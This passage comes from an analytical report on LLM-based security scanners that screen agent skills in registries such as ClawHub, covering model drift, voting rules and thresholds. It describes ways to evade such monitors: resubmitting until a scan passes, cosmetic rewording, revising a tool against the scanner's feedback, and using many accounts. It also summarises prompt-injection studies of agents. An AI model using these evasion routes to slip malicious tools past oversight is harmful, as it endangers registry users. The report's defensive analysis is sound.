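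The 45.8% is based on a higher threshold than the 48.7% that SkillSpector flagged in May. In the sample records of the May dataset, a SkillSpector score of 20 counts as clean and a score of 26 as suspicious, whereas DO NOT INSTALL starts at 51 according to SkillSpector's README. Four of the ten skills that SkillSpector flagged in those records scored below 51. If this proportion held for the whole snapshot, SkillSpector would have advised against installing only about 30% of skills in May, so the share may have risen considerably by the time of the crawl. This estimate relies on only ten records. Even if it is right, the rise could be due to a different mix of skills, a new SkillSpector release or another model behind it.

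### A new judge within weeks

ClawHub used a smaller model earlier in the year. ClawHub's *Skill Audit by Raini* (2026) lists gpt-5-mini as the judge on February 11, and so does ClawHub's *clawscan* (2026) on March 10. The same model issued a verdict in ClawHub's *Mcp Security Audit* (2026) as late as April 27. Less than five weeks later, nearly every verdict in the snapshot came from GPT-5.5.

ClawHub cannot have achieved this by using the new model only for new submissions. In 19 of the 24 sample records, the static check ran within the same hour on April 30, which looks like a bulk rescan of the catalog. All 24 list gpt-5.5 as the judge. The dataset doesn't date ClawScan's own verdict, so the new model may have reviewed these skills that day or later.

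Both models must therefore have evaluated many of the same files. Comparing their verdicts would measure drift across thousands of skills in a working registry, without a special experiment. OpenClaw has not published such a comparison. The dataset contains one verdict for the latest version of each skill, and where ClawHub replaced a verdict by gpt-5-mini, the older one is missing. OpenClaw also has not released total counts for gpt-5-mini, which would at least show whether the new model flags more skills.

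A few pages show some results from both periods. The most promising are about Skill Review, a tool by Oliver Drobnik that collects ClawHub's security results for a user's installed skills and writes a report. ClawHub's *Skill Review* (2026) records that gpt-5-mini judged version 0.2.4 benign with high confidence on March 3. On May 10, ClawHub gave the skill the status "Review".

Both assessments cover two of the program's features: it reads a file called suppressions.json, and it can take the user's VirusTotal key from a local settings file. The March assessment rated both acceptable. The May assessment accepted the key access as part of the skill's purpose but flagged the suppressions. They can change another skill's result from "Suspicious" or "Malicious" to "Acknowledged" in the report, and the skill's SKILL.md does not disclose this, so a user could miss a serious warning. The objection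 is reasonable, and it does not appear in the March assessment.

The verdict may have changed because Drobnik uploaded a new version of the skill in between. The May page doesn't give the version number, so a reader can't rule this out. Even an unchanged skill could have moved from "benign" to "Review" because of a new model, new instructions or a new set of labels. The May page doesn't name the model, and the old and new labels don't correspond exactly. ClawHub's public audit pages now use Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious, and according to OpenClaw, a skill marked "Review" may still be legitimate.

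Future data may be more useful, because OpenClaw describes the dataset as "weekly refreshed" and a series of weekly snapshots would show when the verdict on an unchanged version changed. Counting these changes would still underestimate instability, since a verdict can only change if ClawHub scans the skill again. The records also give the model's name as "gpt-5.5" without a date, so they would not show whether OpenAI had updated the model under that name.

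### What a publisher can do after a flag

According to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, an earlier documentation page, owners who think ClawHub has wrongly flagged a skill can request a rescan with a single command. For some moderated skills, they can also appeal and explain what has changed or why the flag is wrong. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes another route. If a scanner marks a version as malicious, the publisher downloads the stored scan results, fixes the problem, raises the version number and uploads the skill again. That page's appeal form is for people who have lost access to their accounts. The page does not mention the rescan command, so it is unclear whether owners can still use it.

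The likely explanation for a changed ClawHub verdict depends on what else changed between scans. A rescan applies the current scanner to the same files, so a different result points to run-to-run variation or drift. After a new upload, the edits may explain the difference. Publishers can also attach a note for ClawScan about behavior that might look unusual, such as network access. The note becomes part of the model's input, so the verdict may change even if the skill's files stay the same.

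A wrong verdict can affect more than one skill. Under the older rules preserved in the copy of ClawHub's code, a static match with a malicious signature places the publisher under a moderation hold, which hides all of their skills and any they publish later. An administrator can lift the hold after confirming a false positive. The current documentation still provides for holds after severe findings but does not specify which findings trigger them.

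In *False positive*, a complaint on GitHub, the publisher iret77 objected that the skill clawsy had been flagged as suspicious. Version 0.9.33 had included shell scripts and server components, but version 0.9.35 contained only two Markdown files, and iret77 believed the flag was left over from the older package. This one publisher's account does not establish that the flag was wrong, since a skill without code can still be dangerous. It is also not evidence of an unstable scanner, because the files had changed.

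If iret77 was right, though, the fault was in ClawHub's record-keeping, and a better model would not have prevented it. A rescan could clear such a leftover flag, but it would also give a skill that ClawScan had correctly flagged another chance to pass.

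## Submitting a tool again until it passes

If a registry scans every submission afresh, a publisher whose tool it has blocked can submit the tool again and hope for a different verdict. Let p be the pass probability, the chance that one scan lets a given malicious tool through. If p stays the same and the scans are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one pass is therefore

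1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Pass probability | Chance of a pass within 5 attempts | Within 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | almost 100% | 4 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 22 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 2,302 |

A scanner that catches a tool nine times out of ten thus has a 90% chance of passing it at least once in 22 attempts. If the registry decides by a vote over several scans, the formula still holds, with p as the chance that the vote passes the tool.

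Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, simulated authors resubmitting skills to a registry that lists a skill only if tests show it helps an agent. A useless skill got through within five attempts 12.7% of the time and within 20 attempts 42.4% of the time, which implies a pass rate of about 2.7% per attempt. They prove that if this rate never falls below some fixed level above zero, a persistent author will eventually succeed. Their tests measure usefulness rather than safety, and each attempt uses newly drawn tasks, so all useless skills have about the same chance of passing. Malicious tools probably differ far more in how often a scanner passes them.

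### Why an average pass probability misleads

A registry's operators usually know only the average probability that a malicious tool passes a scan. A recall of 90% on a test set, for example, means that this average is 10%. All three collections of malicious tools in this table have that average.

| Collection | Tools that pass at least once in 1 scan | In 3 scans | In 22 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
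| Every tool passes 10% of its scans | 10% | 27% | 90% |
| One tool in five passes half its scans, the rest none | 10% | 17.5% | 20% |
| One tool in ten passes every scan, the rest none | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last collection, an attacker gains nothing by repeating the scan, because each tool passes either the first time or never. Putting the average pass probability into the formula gives the worst case, in which all tools have the same probability. Repetition helps the attacker less when the probabilities vary more between tools.

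The repeated scans by Yang and colleagues include examples near both extremes. If each of the 100 attacks in Skill-Inject had the same 15% chance of passing skill-scanner, about 39 would have passed at least once in three scans, but at most about 18 did. If each of the 95 attacks in MalWild had the same 27% chance of passing AI-Infra-Guard, 59 would have passed at least once, and at least 49 did. An attacker would therefore gain little by resubmitting the Skill-Inject attacks to skill-scanner, but a lot by resubmitting the MalWild attacks to AI-Infra-Guard.

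### Identical files, cosmetic edits and guided revisions

When a publisher resubmits identical files, only run-to-run variation or drift can change the verdict. If a scanner's verdicts don't vary between runs, each tool has a pass probability of 0 or 1, so resubmitting can't help until someone changes the scanner. After such a change, one attempt may be enough. For example, most of the MalWild attacks that AI-Infra-Guard blocked with Qwen3.6 would pass after a switch to DeepSeek-V4.

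Even a deterministic scanner may return a new verdict after a cosmetic edit, because the edit changes the scanner's input even though the tool does the same thing. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models whether single conditions taken from laws and company rules could be settled by a fixed computer check or needed judgment. When the conditions were reworded with a template that preserved their meaning, Claude Opus changed its label on 33% of borderline conditions but only 5% of the controls, and GPT-4o on 44% and 7%.

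The labels have nothing to do with safety, and the size of the effect depended on the model and the method of rewording. The experiment is still relevant because it changed the item under review, which a publisher controls, whereas Weng and colleagues reworded the policy. If scanners behave similarly, cosmetic edits will mostly help tools already close to the threshold.

Rewording may also change more verdicts than asking again. In another test, Rhodes had a model extract the same facts from the same records five times at a temperature of 1, and all five answers agreed for the typical condition. That test used a different task and covered only 20 conditions, so the comparison is tentative.

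Trying several variants of an attack raises its chance of success less than the formula suggests. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), the source of the dataset of that name, tested whether agents carry out harmful instructions hidden in skills. The table compares its results with those expected from five independent attempts if every attack had the same chance of success.

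| Model | Success in a single run | Success in at least one of five variants | Expected if all attacks were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% | 96% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% | 58% |

The single runs and the five-variant test used different sets of attacks, so the comparison is rough. But the gap is so large that some attacks probably work on a given model almost every time and others almost never. Schmotz and colleagues measured what agents did after loading a skill, so their results do not show how often a scanner would have passed the same variants.

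A publisher who uses the scanner's report to revise a tool can raise the probability of passing with each attempt. If attempt k passes with probability pₖ, the chance of at least one pass in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If the first version has a 1% chance of passing and each revision doubles it, the chance of at least one pass in seven attempts is 82%, compared with 7% if the probability stayed at 1%.

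Honest publishers use the same reports to remove real problems, as OpenClaw tells them to. A later pass may mean that the publisher removed the harmful behavior, or only that the scanner no longer reports it.

### A contest in which attackers received feedback

The best available figures on guided attempts come from *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public contest where 839 participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated assistant send an unauthorized message. The participants knew in general terms how the defenses worked, received feedback on each submission, and faced no penalty for failures. The organizers counted how many submissions each successful team made before its first success.

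| Defense | Average submissions before first success | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | ± 426 |
| Detector that reads a model's internal activity | 159 | ± 519 |
| Language-model judge | 506 | ± 948 |

Getting past the judge took almost six times as many submissions, on average, as getting past the classifier. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, they are almost twice the average for the judge and nearly five times the average for the classifier. A constant pass probability would make the standard deviation about equal to the average, so the judge's average of 506 submissions does not imply that each one had about a 0.2% chance of passing. Some teams must have needed far fewer attempts than others, which is plausible because teams differed in skill, the levels differed in difficulty, and everyone could learn from feedback.

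The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort an attacker should expect. On the fourth level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried beat the classifier and 32% beat the judge. When the organizers later replayed the first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, the judge detected 99.4% of them. A judge can therefore detect nearly every attack in a fixed collection and still be beaten by about a third of the teams that try.

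An email that got past the detector still had to work. In the first phase, about 4% of the undetected submissions made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 19% of the detected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between avoiding detection and achieving the attack's goal. Part of the gap may have another cause, because one defense had no detector and all its submissions counted as undetected. If the trade-off is real, some malicious tools that eventually pass a scanner will have lost much of their effect by then.

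The contest ended in April 2025, and today's judges are much stronger, so we can infer little about a current scanner of agent tools from the figure of 506. Attackers have better models too. After the contest, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks without revising any of them, and 18% worked against GPT-5.4-mini. An attacker can also automate 500 attempts, which would be a lot of work by hand.

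### Mass copying at ClawHub

There appears to be no documented case of a publisher resubmitting a rejected tool to a registry until it passed. The lack of reports is weak evidence that this does not happen, because registries rarely publish rejected submissions and ClawHub's dataset omits earlier verdicts.

Attackers have uploaded many copies. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* reports that one account published 28 versions of the same auto-updater skill. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes the campaign's packages to 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. These uploads were not retries after a rejection. According to Unit 42, ClawHub started screening skills with VirusTotal because such campaigns had been discovered.

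Submitting copies would still work like retrying at a registry that scans each copy separately. If a skill has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 28 copies gets listed is 95%, and the attacker does not have to wait for a rejection. Exact copies are common. When Yang and colleagues removed them from one collection of malicious skills found in registries, the collection shrank from 703 skills to 193.

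### Limiting what another attempt can gain

To prevent identical files from being rescanned until they pass, a registry can store one verdict per content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files' exact bytes. If the same files arrive again, from any account, the registry returns the stored verdict. A registry that did this would have run only 193 scans for the 703 skills in that collection. The hash should cover file paths and contents but leave out the registry's own metadata, as the fingerprints of Yang and colleagues do. Otherwise, a new listing name would trigger another scan.

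This measure has no effect on edited files, because changing a single byte changes the hash. It also preserves mistakes, since a malicious tool that passed by luck stays listed and an honest publisher whose tool was blocked by chance cannot clear the block by rescanning. The registry therefore still needs to rescan stored tools when it improves the scanner, and to decide what to do if a verdict changes.

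One solution is to keep a tool blocked, even if it passes later scans, until a person clears it. This prevents a change of model from releasing tools that the old model caught. But rescans can still remove listed tools, so false positives accumulate if the registry rescans often. If a benign tool has an independent 1% chance of being blocked in each monthly rescan, the registry will block about 11% of such tools within a year, because the chance of at least one block grows with each scan, just as an attacker's chance of passing grows with each submission.

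Lasting blocks are practical only for the most serious verdicts, because people have to review the blocked skills. A small team could review the roughly 200 skills that ClawScan rated malicious in the May snapshot, but could hardly review the 25,000 or so that it rated suspicious.

To deal with edited files, the registry has to recognize when a new submission is a version of an old one. Chettupalli and Dingari link submissions by the author's key, the type of task and the similarity of the skills. *SkillScreen* (2026) uses a benchmark that sorts malicious skills into 4,575 structural families, so software can probably find many such links. In the second phase of the email contest, a blocklist recognized paraphrases of earlier attacks, and no submission beat all the defenses combined when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant. But the organizers had strengthened several defenses at once, so the blocklist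 may be only part of the reason.

Similarity can also implicate innocent publishers. Each attack in Skill-Inject closely resembles its harmless original. If a registry automatically extended a block to every similar skill, an attacker could get a competitor's skill removed by submitting a poisoned copy. When similar skills come from different publishers, the registry should review them rather than block them automatically.

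Once the registry has linked the versions, it can make each attempt harder to pass than the last. Chettupalli and Dingari give all versions of a skill a shared error budget of 5%. The chance of wrongly admitting a useless skill is capped at 2.2% on the first attempt, 0.72% on the second, 0.38% on the third, and so on. These caps never add up to more than 5%, so the chance that a useless version ever gets in stays within 5% however often the author tries. In their simulation, a useless skill passed within 20 attempts 2.4% of the time, instead of 42.4%.

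The amount of testing honest authors need rises slowly with each attempt. By the paper's figures, a typical helpful skill needs about 63 test tasks on its first attempt and roughly twice as many on its tenth. A language-model scanner cannot offer the same guarantee, because nobody knows its error probability for a particular malicious tool and the registry cannot set that probability to 0.38%. The registry can still require stronger evidence of safety after each rejection, or a human review after the second.

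A registry can limit n directly by counting attempts per publisher. With a pass probability of 10%, a limit of three attempts keeps the chance of passing at 27%. But someone with 12 accounts, the number VPNCentral links to the campaign, would have 36 attempts and a 98% chance. These limits fail if the registry cannot tell that several accounts belong to the same person. Chettupalli and Dingari leave this problem to identity checks or a deposit that the tool's author can lose. Even investigators may be unsure whether the same person runs two accounts. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* found two accounts sending users to the same malicious site, but could not say whether one attacker ran both or two attackers shared the infrastructure.

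Delays and fees discourage repeated attempts without requiring an exact limit. If each attempt passes with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. With a 10% chance of passing and a one-day wait per attempt, that takes ten days on average, while an honest publisher whose tool passes 90% of scans waits 1.1 days. Delays are less effective against someone who submits from many accounts at once, but a fee still applies to every attempt. A registry that charges no fee pays for the attacker's scans, which cost up to $0.55 each in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

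### Publishers who need another scan

Because malicious tools are rare, most blocked tools may well be harmless. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 submitted tools are malicious, and a scanner blocks 90% of malicious tools and 10% of benign ones. If all its errors are random, and these rates apply to each tool on every scan, rescanning the blocked tools has the following effect.

| Scan | Malicious tools newly listed | Benign tools newly listed | Benign tools still blocked |
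|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 1.0 | 891 | 99 |
| First rescan | 0.9 | 89 | 10 |
| Second rescan | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

The first rescan clears 89 honest publishers and lets in about one more malicious tool. The second clears only nine publishers and lets in nearly as many malicious tools as the first. Under these assumptions, the case for allowing one rescan is good, and the case for allowing more is much weaker. A registry where one malicious tool can do great damage may reasonably allow no rescans.

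If the errors are systematic, a rescan helps neither honest publishers nor attackers. A publisher whose skill triggers skill-scanner's faulty rule about Bash will get the same false positive every time. Automatic rescans thus help honest publishers only where they also help attackers. On appeal, a human reviewer can tell the two apart, provided they read the files instead of just rerunning the scanner. For a revised tool, the reviewer could start by comparing the versions to check whether the publisher removed the harmful behavior or only described it differently.

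Withholding the scanner's report would slow guided revisions, but it would leave honest publishers guessing about what to fix. It would also achieve little at a registry whose scanner anyone can download.

### Whether randomness protects a registry

The argument for a scanner whose verdicts vary is that attackers can run a fixed, public one on their own computers and revise a tool until it passes. They can then submit it once, so stored verdicts and retry limits never apply. Yang and colleagues rebuilt ClawHub's rule-based engine from its public code, and their copy reproduced the decisions and findings in all six published reports they checked. Scanners that use a model are also cheap to run, at $0.0004 to $0.55 per skill. If the registry's scan varies, a tool that passed on the attacker's computer may still be rejected.

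However, randomness only prevents the attacker from being certain that a tool will pass. If a version passes all 20 of 20 private scans, the attacker can be 95% confident that its pass probability is at least 86%. At the highest price above, those scans cost about $11. Randomness also gives everyone else a reason to keep resubmitting, including attackers who never test their tools privately, and it blocks some honest publishers by chance.

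A better source of uncertainty is something the registry chooses only after the publisher has submitted the files. In Chettupalli and Dingari's system, the registry records the skill's hash, then draws the test tasks using a random number generated afterwards. They tested it on a skill containing the answers to 300 public example tasks. An agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 12 of 191 newly drawn tasks with the skill and 12 without it, so having the old answers gave no advantage. They also submitted one useless skill five times, and the system refused it each time. These refusals are weak evidence, because a system with a constant 2.7% chance of passing the skill would also refuse it all five times with 87% probability.

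A registry could adapt this idea by recording a tool's hash, then choosing one of several scanner prompts or models and keeping that choice and the verdict for those files. Attackers could not know in advance which prompt or model they would face, and submitting the same files again would return the same verdict. The registry would choose again for an edited version unless it linked that version to the old one, so an attacker with many unlinked accounts could still keep trying.

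## Setting thresholds and combining repeated scans

A registry that scans each tool several times needs a rule for turning the results into one decision. Suppose a scanner flags a malicious tool in 60% of scans and a benign one in 10%, where a flag means that the scan on its own would block the tool. If the scans are independent and each flags the tool with probability p, the chance of exactly k flags in n scans is

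C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n scans. A majority rule over three scans blocks a tool that gets two or three flags, so it blocks the malicious tool with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8%. The last column of the table applies the resubmission formula to a publisher who submits the malicious tool five times and gets fresh scans each time.

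| Rule | Malicious tool blocked | Benign tool blocked | Malicious tool passes at least once in five submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | 60% | 10% | 92.2% |
| Majority of three | 64.8% | 2.8% | 88.6% |
| Any flag in three | 93.6% | 27.1% | 28.2% |
| Two flags in five | 91.3% | 8.1% | 36.6% |
| Four flags in ten | 94.5% | 1.3% | 24.5% |

Blocking a tool when a majority of three scans flag it removes most of the false alarms but barely improves detection, and the attacker still gets through nearly nine times in ten. Blocking on any flag stops most attacks but also blocks more than a quarter of the benign tools. With more scans, the registry can improve both detection and the false alarm rate if it sets the cutoff somewhere between 10% and 60% of the scans, which need not be half.

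Scanning each skill ten times can be inexpensive, but ensuring that the scans are independent is harder. At the prices Yang and colleagues used, scanning 1,000 skills ten times with skill-vetter would cost about $12 with Qwen3.6 and about $5,000 with GPT-5.4.

### Errors that repeat

The 60% in the example applies to a single tool. If the figure is instead an average over many malicious tools, the same rules can give quite different results.

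| How often scans flag the malicious tools | One scan | Majority of three | Any flag in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool in 60% of scans | 60% | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| Half the tools in 90%, half in 30% | 60% | 59.4% | 82.8% |
| 60% of the tools always, the rest never | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, the errors are the same in every run, so rescanning cannot average them out. In the middle row, majority voting lowers recall because it makes each tool's more common verdict even more likely, and for half of these tools that verdict is a pass. If a single scan flags a tool 30% of the time, a majority vote flags it 21.6% of the time with three scans and 5% of the time with fifteen.

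When Yang and colleagues repeated their scans, SkillSpector missed different OASB attacks from run to run, while skill-scanner missed mostly the same Skill-Inject attacks each time. Over three runs, SkillSpector gave mixed verdicts on about 56 OASB skills, presumably all malicious. Each of these passed at least once, so blocking every skill flagged in any run would have caught at least 19 more attacks than an average run and raised recall above 80%. For skill-scanner on Skill-Inject, the same rule would have caught at most two more attacks.

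*Too Consistent to Detect* calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all repeat it. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether reasoning makes such repetition more likely. The study switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and asked each question eight times. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions that a model got wrong more often than right, from 37% to 14% on average, and a vote is most likely to fail on these questions. The questions came from mathematics and multiple-choice tests, so the effects may differ in size for scanners.

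Weighting the votes by the model's confidence seems to add little. Althoubi tried seven such methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none beat a plain majority after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Cisco's consensus mode

Cisco's skill-scanner has a built-in consensus mode. According to Cisco's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it runs the language-model analyzer several times, preferably an odd number, and keeps only findings that appear in a majority of runs. Cisco offers this mode to reduce false positives, and it should work for those that appear in only a few runs.

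Requiring consensus also loses real detections. If the model reports the upload in the CSV skill in 30% of runs, consensus over three runs keeps the finding only 21.6% of the time. Voting on findings can also be stricter than voting on verdicts. Suppose half of the 60% of scans that flag the malicious tool report only data exfiltration, and the other half report only prompt injection. A majority vote on verdicts blocks the tool 64.8% of the time, but a majority vote on findings blocks it only 43.2% of the time, because two flags for different reasons don't count toward the same majority. How often this happens depends on how the program matches findings that are worded differently.

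The gain may also be modest. In Snyk's test, one round of reviews across all applications and configurations produced an average of about 71 findings outside the reference list. Keeping only the findings reported by a majority of five reviews would leave 57, about a fifth fewer. These would still include the SQL injection that all 25 reviews wrongly reported.

Skill-scanner's fixed rules limit the gain further, because consensus applies only to the model's findings. With Qwen3.6, skill-scanner blocked 105 of 591 benign skills, but the rules alone account for 71 of those. Consensus could cut the false positive rate from 17.8% to 12.0% at best. Of the 843 attacks that skill-scanner caught, 523 depended on the model, and consensus could miss those that the model reports in fewer than half its runs. A registry that is more concerned about missed attacks could instead run the scanner three times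 and block a skill if any run blocks it.

### Votes across different models

If one model repeats its errors, a natural remedy is to ask several models. How much this helps depends on whether they make mistakes on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with the correlation ρ between judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. They convert it into an effective number of independent judges:

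n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten open-weight judges, choosing the better of two answers, had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each far more accurate, at 91–93%, but had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

The same formula works for repeated scans. If a scanner errs at rate e, two runs disagree with probability 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ), so we can calculate the correlation ρ from the error rate and the flip rate. The table uses Yang and colleagues' results with Qwen3.6. The correlations are approximate because the error rates come from the main evaluation and the flip rates from the three repeated runs.

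| Scanner | Error rate | Flip rate | Error correlation between runs | Three runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 10% | 3% | 0.83 | 1.1 scans |
| skill-vetter | 7% | 6% | 0.52 | 1.5 scans |
| SkillSpector | 22% | 18% | 0.46 | 1.6 scans |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 13% | 17% | 0.26 | 2.0 scans |

By this measure, repeating skill-scanner adds almost nothing, while AI-Infra-Guard gains the most from repetition because its verdicts vary the most relative to its error rate. Three leading models from different companies were no more independent than three runs of skill-vetter. The tasks differ too much for a firm ranking, and Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a vote. Even so, a different vendor is weak evidence of independent judgment. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading judges from different providers shared about as many errors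 as judges from the same provider, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that models from the same developer are more alike.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges. On one dataset, the panel scored 72.0% and the best single model scored 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have scored about 94%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

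Adding a weak model to a majority vote can make a tool scanner miss more attacks. AI-Infra-Guard blocked 69 of MalWild's 95 attacks with Qwen3.6, 45 with GPT-5.4 and 9 with DeepSeek-V4. Any majority of the three must include GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V4, so a majority vote could have blocked at most 54 attacks, fewer than Qwen3.6 blocked alone. Blocking a tool whenever any model flags it produces at least as many false alarms as the strictest model does. In skill-vetter, this rule would block at least the 182 benign skills (31%) that GPT-5.4 blocked.

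Mixing models of different kinds looks more promising for reducing shared errors, but it can lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found almost no error correlation (0.07) between leading models and small open-weight ones, and a panel of both was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. Because the small models are less accurate, the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

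*SkillScreen*, a small model trained on labeled skills to output a maliciousness score without writing any text, offers a closer test. On one test set, GPT-5.5 missed 419 malicious skills, and all five trained copies of SkillScreen caught 346 of them. On skills from an unfamiliar source, the copies flagged all 90 benign examples built from a template, while GPT-5.5 read the commands and flagged none. The two evidently fail on different skills, but this may not hold for every trained scorer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a similar model on grading tasks. A registry should measure the overlap on its own labeled tools before paying for a panel. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend choosing the voting rule on a small set of trusted examples.

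### Choosing a threshold from costs

The best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and on how many submissions are malicious. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submitted tools are malicious, the flag rates are 60% and 10% as before, and a miss does as much harm as 50 false alarms.

| Rule, three scans | Malicious tools missed | Benign tools blocked | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
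| Block on three flags | 7.8 | 1 | 393 |
| Block on two or more | 3.5 | 28 | 204 |
| Block on any flag | 0.6 | 268 | 300 |

The majority rule does the least overall harm. Switching to a rule that blocks a tool if any scan flags it would block 241 more benign tools and stop 2.9 more attacks, so the switch is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more harm than about 84 false alarms.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any number of scans. Each flag multiplies the odds that the tool is malicious by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and each pass multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.9. The starting odds are 10 to 990. With one flag in three scans, the odds become

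(10 / 990) × 6 × (0.4 / 0.9)² ≈ 0.012

or about 1 to 84. The registry should block when the odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

The choice of rule depends as much on the share of malicious submissions as on the relative harm of misses and false alarms. If one submission in ten were malicious, any-flag would be the better rule once a miss did as much harm as about eight false alarms. At the rate in the survey of public skills, 157 in 98,380, a miss would have to do as much harm as about 530. Retries favor any-flag. If each attacker submits five times and honest publishers submit once, the majority rule misses 8.9 of the 10 malicious tools and any-flag misses 2.8. Any-flag then has the lower loss in the worked case, 409 against 471. A registry that limits retries can therefore use a more lenient rule.

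In real registries, the flag rates of individual tools are unknown, and thresholds tuned on one collection may not suit the next. *SkillScreen* chose a cutoff meant to catch 99% of malicious skills. This procedure flagged 20–24% of new benign skills from familiar sources and 56–64% of those from unfamiliar sources. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found no detector that combined high recall with few false alarms on unfamiliar sources.

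Asking a language model for a probability gives the registry few thresholds to choose from. The models that *SkillScreen* tested used only 13 to 60 distinct values, and the first cutoff that flagged 99% of malicious skills also flagged at least 87% of benign ones. The registry could instead score a skill by the share of repeated scans that flag it, and *SkillScreen* notes that repeated sampling would make the models' scores finer-grained.

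### A middle band for human review

A registry with reviewers can use two cutoffs, passing tools with few flags, blocking those with many, and sending the rest to a person. In the worked case, suppose the loss from a review is half the loss from a false alarm and the reviewer is always right. Review then has the lowest expected loss when the chance that a tool is malicious is between 1% and 50%.

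| Flags in three scans | Chance that the tool is malicious | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | pass |
| 1 | 1.2% | review |
| 2 | 13.9% | review |
| 3 | 68.6% | block |

This lowers the total cost from 204 to 170, but it sends 275 of the 1,000 tools to reviewers. With ten independent scans, the registry would pass tools with up to three flags, review those with four, and block the rest. Only about 12 tools would need a review. The registry could save money by scanning every tool three times and running the other seven scans only when the first three disagree, but malicious tools that pass all three would then not be scanned again.

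A scanner can give a tool the same wrong verdict on every run, so mixed verdicts do not reveal all of its errors. In tests by Yang and colleagues, skill-scanner gave mixed verdicts on about 70 skills over three runs. Each of these skills was misclassified in one or two of the three runs, so together they account for at most about 47 of the roughly 148 errors per run. Reviewers who saw only skills with mixed verdicts would miss the other hundred or so. For AI-Infra-Guard, skills with mixed verdicts account for at least 120 of about 190 errors per run, but reviewers would have to check some 370 skills to find them. A registry should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of tools that received the same verdict every time.

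The reviewed cases can also improve the scanner. Berlin and Swanda, of Cisco, argue that a disagreement between leading models usually points to an ambiguous sentence in the rules, which an expert should fix rather than settling the disagreement by a vote among models. In tests on chat safety, two models disagreed on up to 66 conversations per 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition, and on fewer than 3 when given a specification of over 300 lines. Detailed rules would probably narrow a scanner's middle band too, though two models that agree may still both be wrong.

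Repeated scans can never show that a blocked tool will stay blocked. If a tool fails all 30 scans, the 95% upper confidence limit on its pass probability is still about 10%, because a tool with pass probability p fails all 30 with probability (1 − p)³⁰, which falls below 5% only when p exceeds 9.5%. To lower that limit to 1%, the registry would need about 300 scans without a pass, and it would have to start over whenever the model or prompt changed, so storing the verdict takes far less work.

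### Whether a model's verdict should block a tool

All these rules assume that enough flags justify a block. People who build scanners and registries disagree about that.

The arguments for automatic blocking are speed and coverage. A malicious skill can steal data the first time someone uses it, and no team can read tens of thousands of submissions. Cisco's skill-scanner supports blocking with an option to fail an automated software build when it reports a finding at or above a chosen severity. In many attacks, the language model's verdict is also the only warning. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the attacks and raised 4 false alarms, while skill-scanner with a language model caught 92.7% and raised 1,465 false alarms.

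Those 1,465 are also the main argument against it. When malicious tools are rare, even agreement between scans is weak evidence that a tool is malicious. In the worked case, about three in ten of the tools flagged in all three scans are benign. At the survey's rate of malicious skills, about three in four would be benign.

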